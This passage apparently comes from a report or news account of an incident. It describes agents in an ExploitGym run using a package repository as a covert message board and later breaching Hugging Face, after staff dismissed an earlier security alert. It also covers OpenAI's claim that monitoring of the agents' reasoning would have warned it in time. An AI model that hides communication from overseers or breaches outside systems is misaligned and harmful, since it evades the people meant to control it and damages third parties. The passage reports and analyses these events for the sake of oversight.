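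OpenAI had already missed one such chance on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack, when a security alert led its staff to discover that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim benefits from hindsight, but if it is right, the agents' reasoning alone contained enough evidence to warn the team before the breach.
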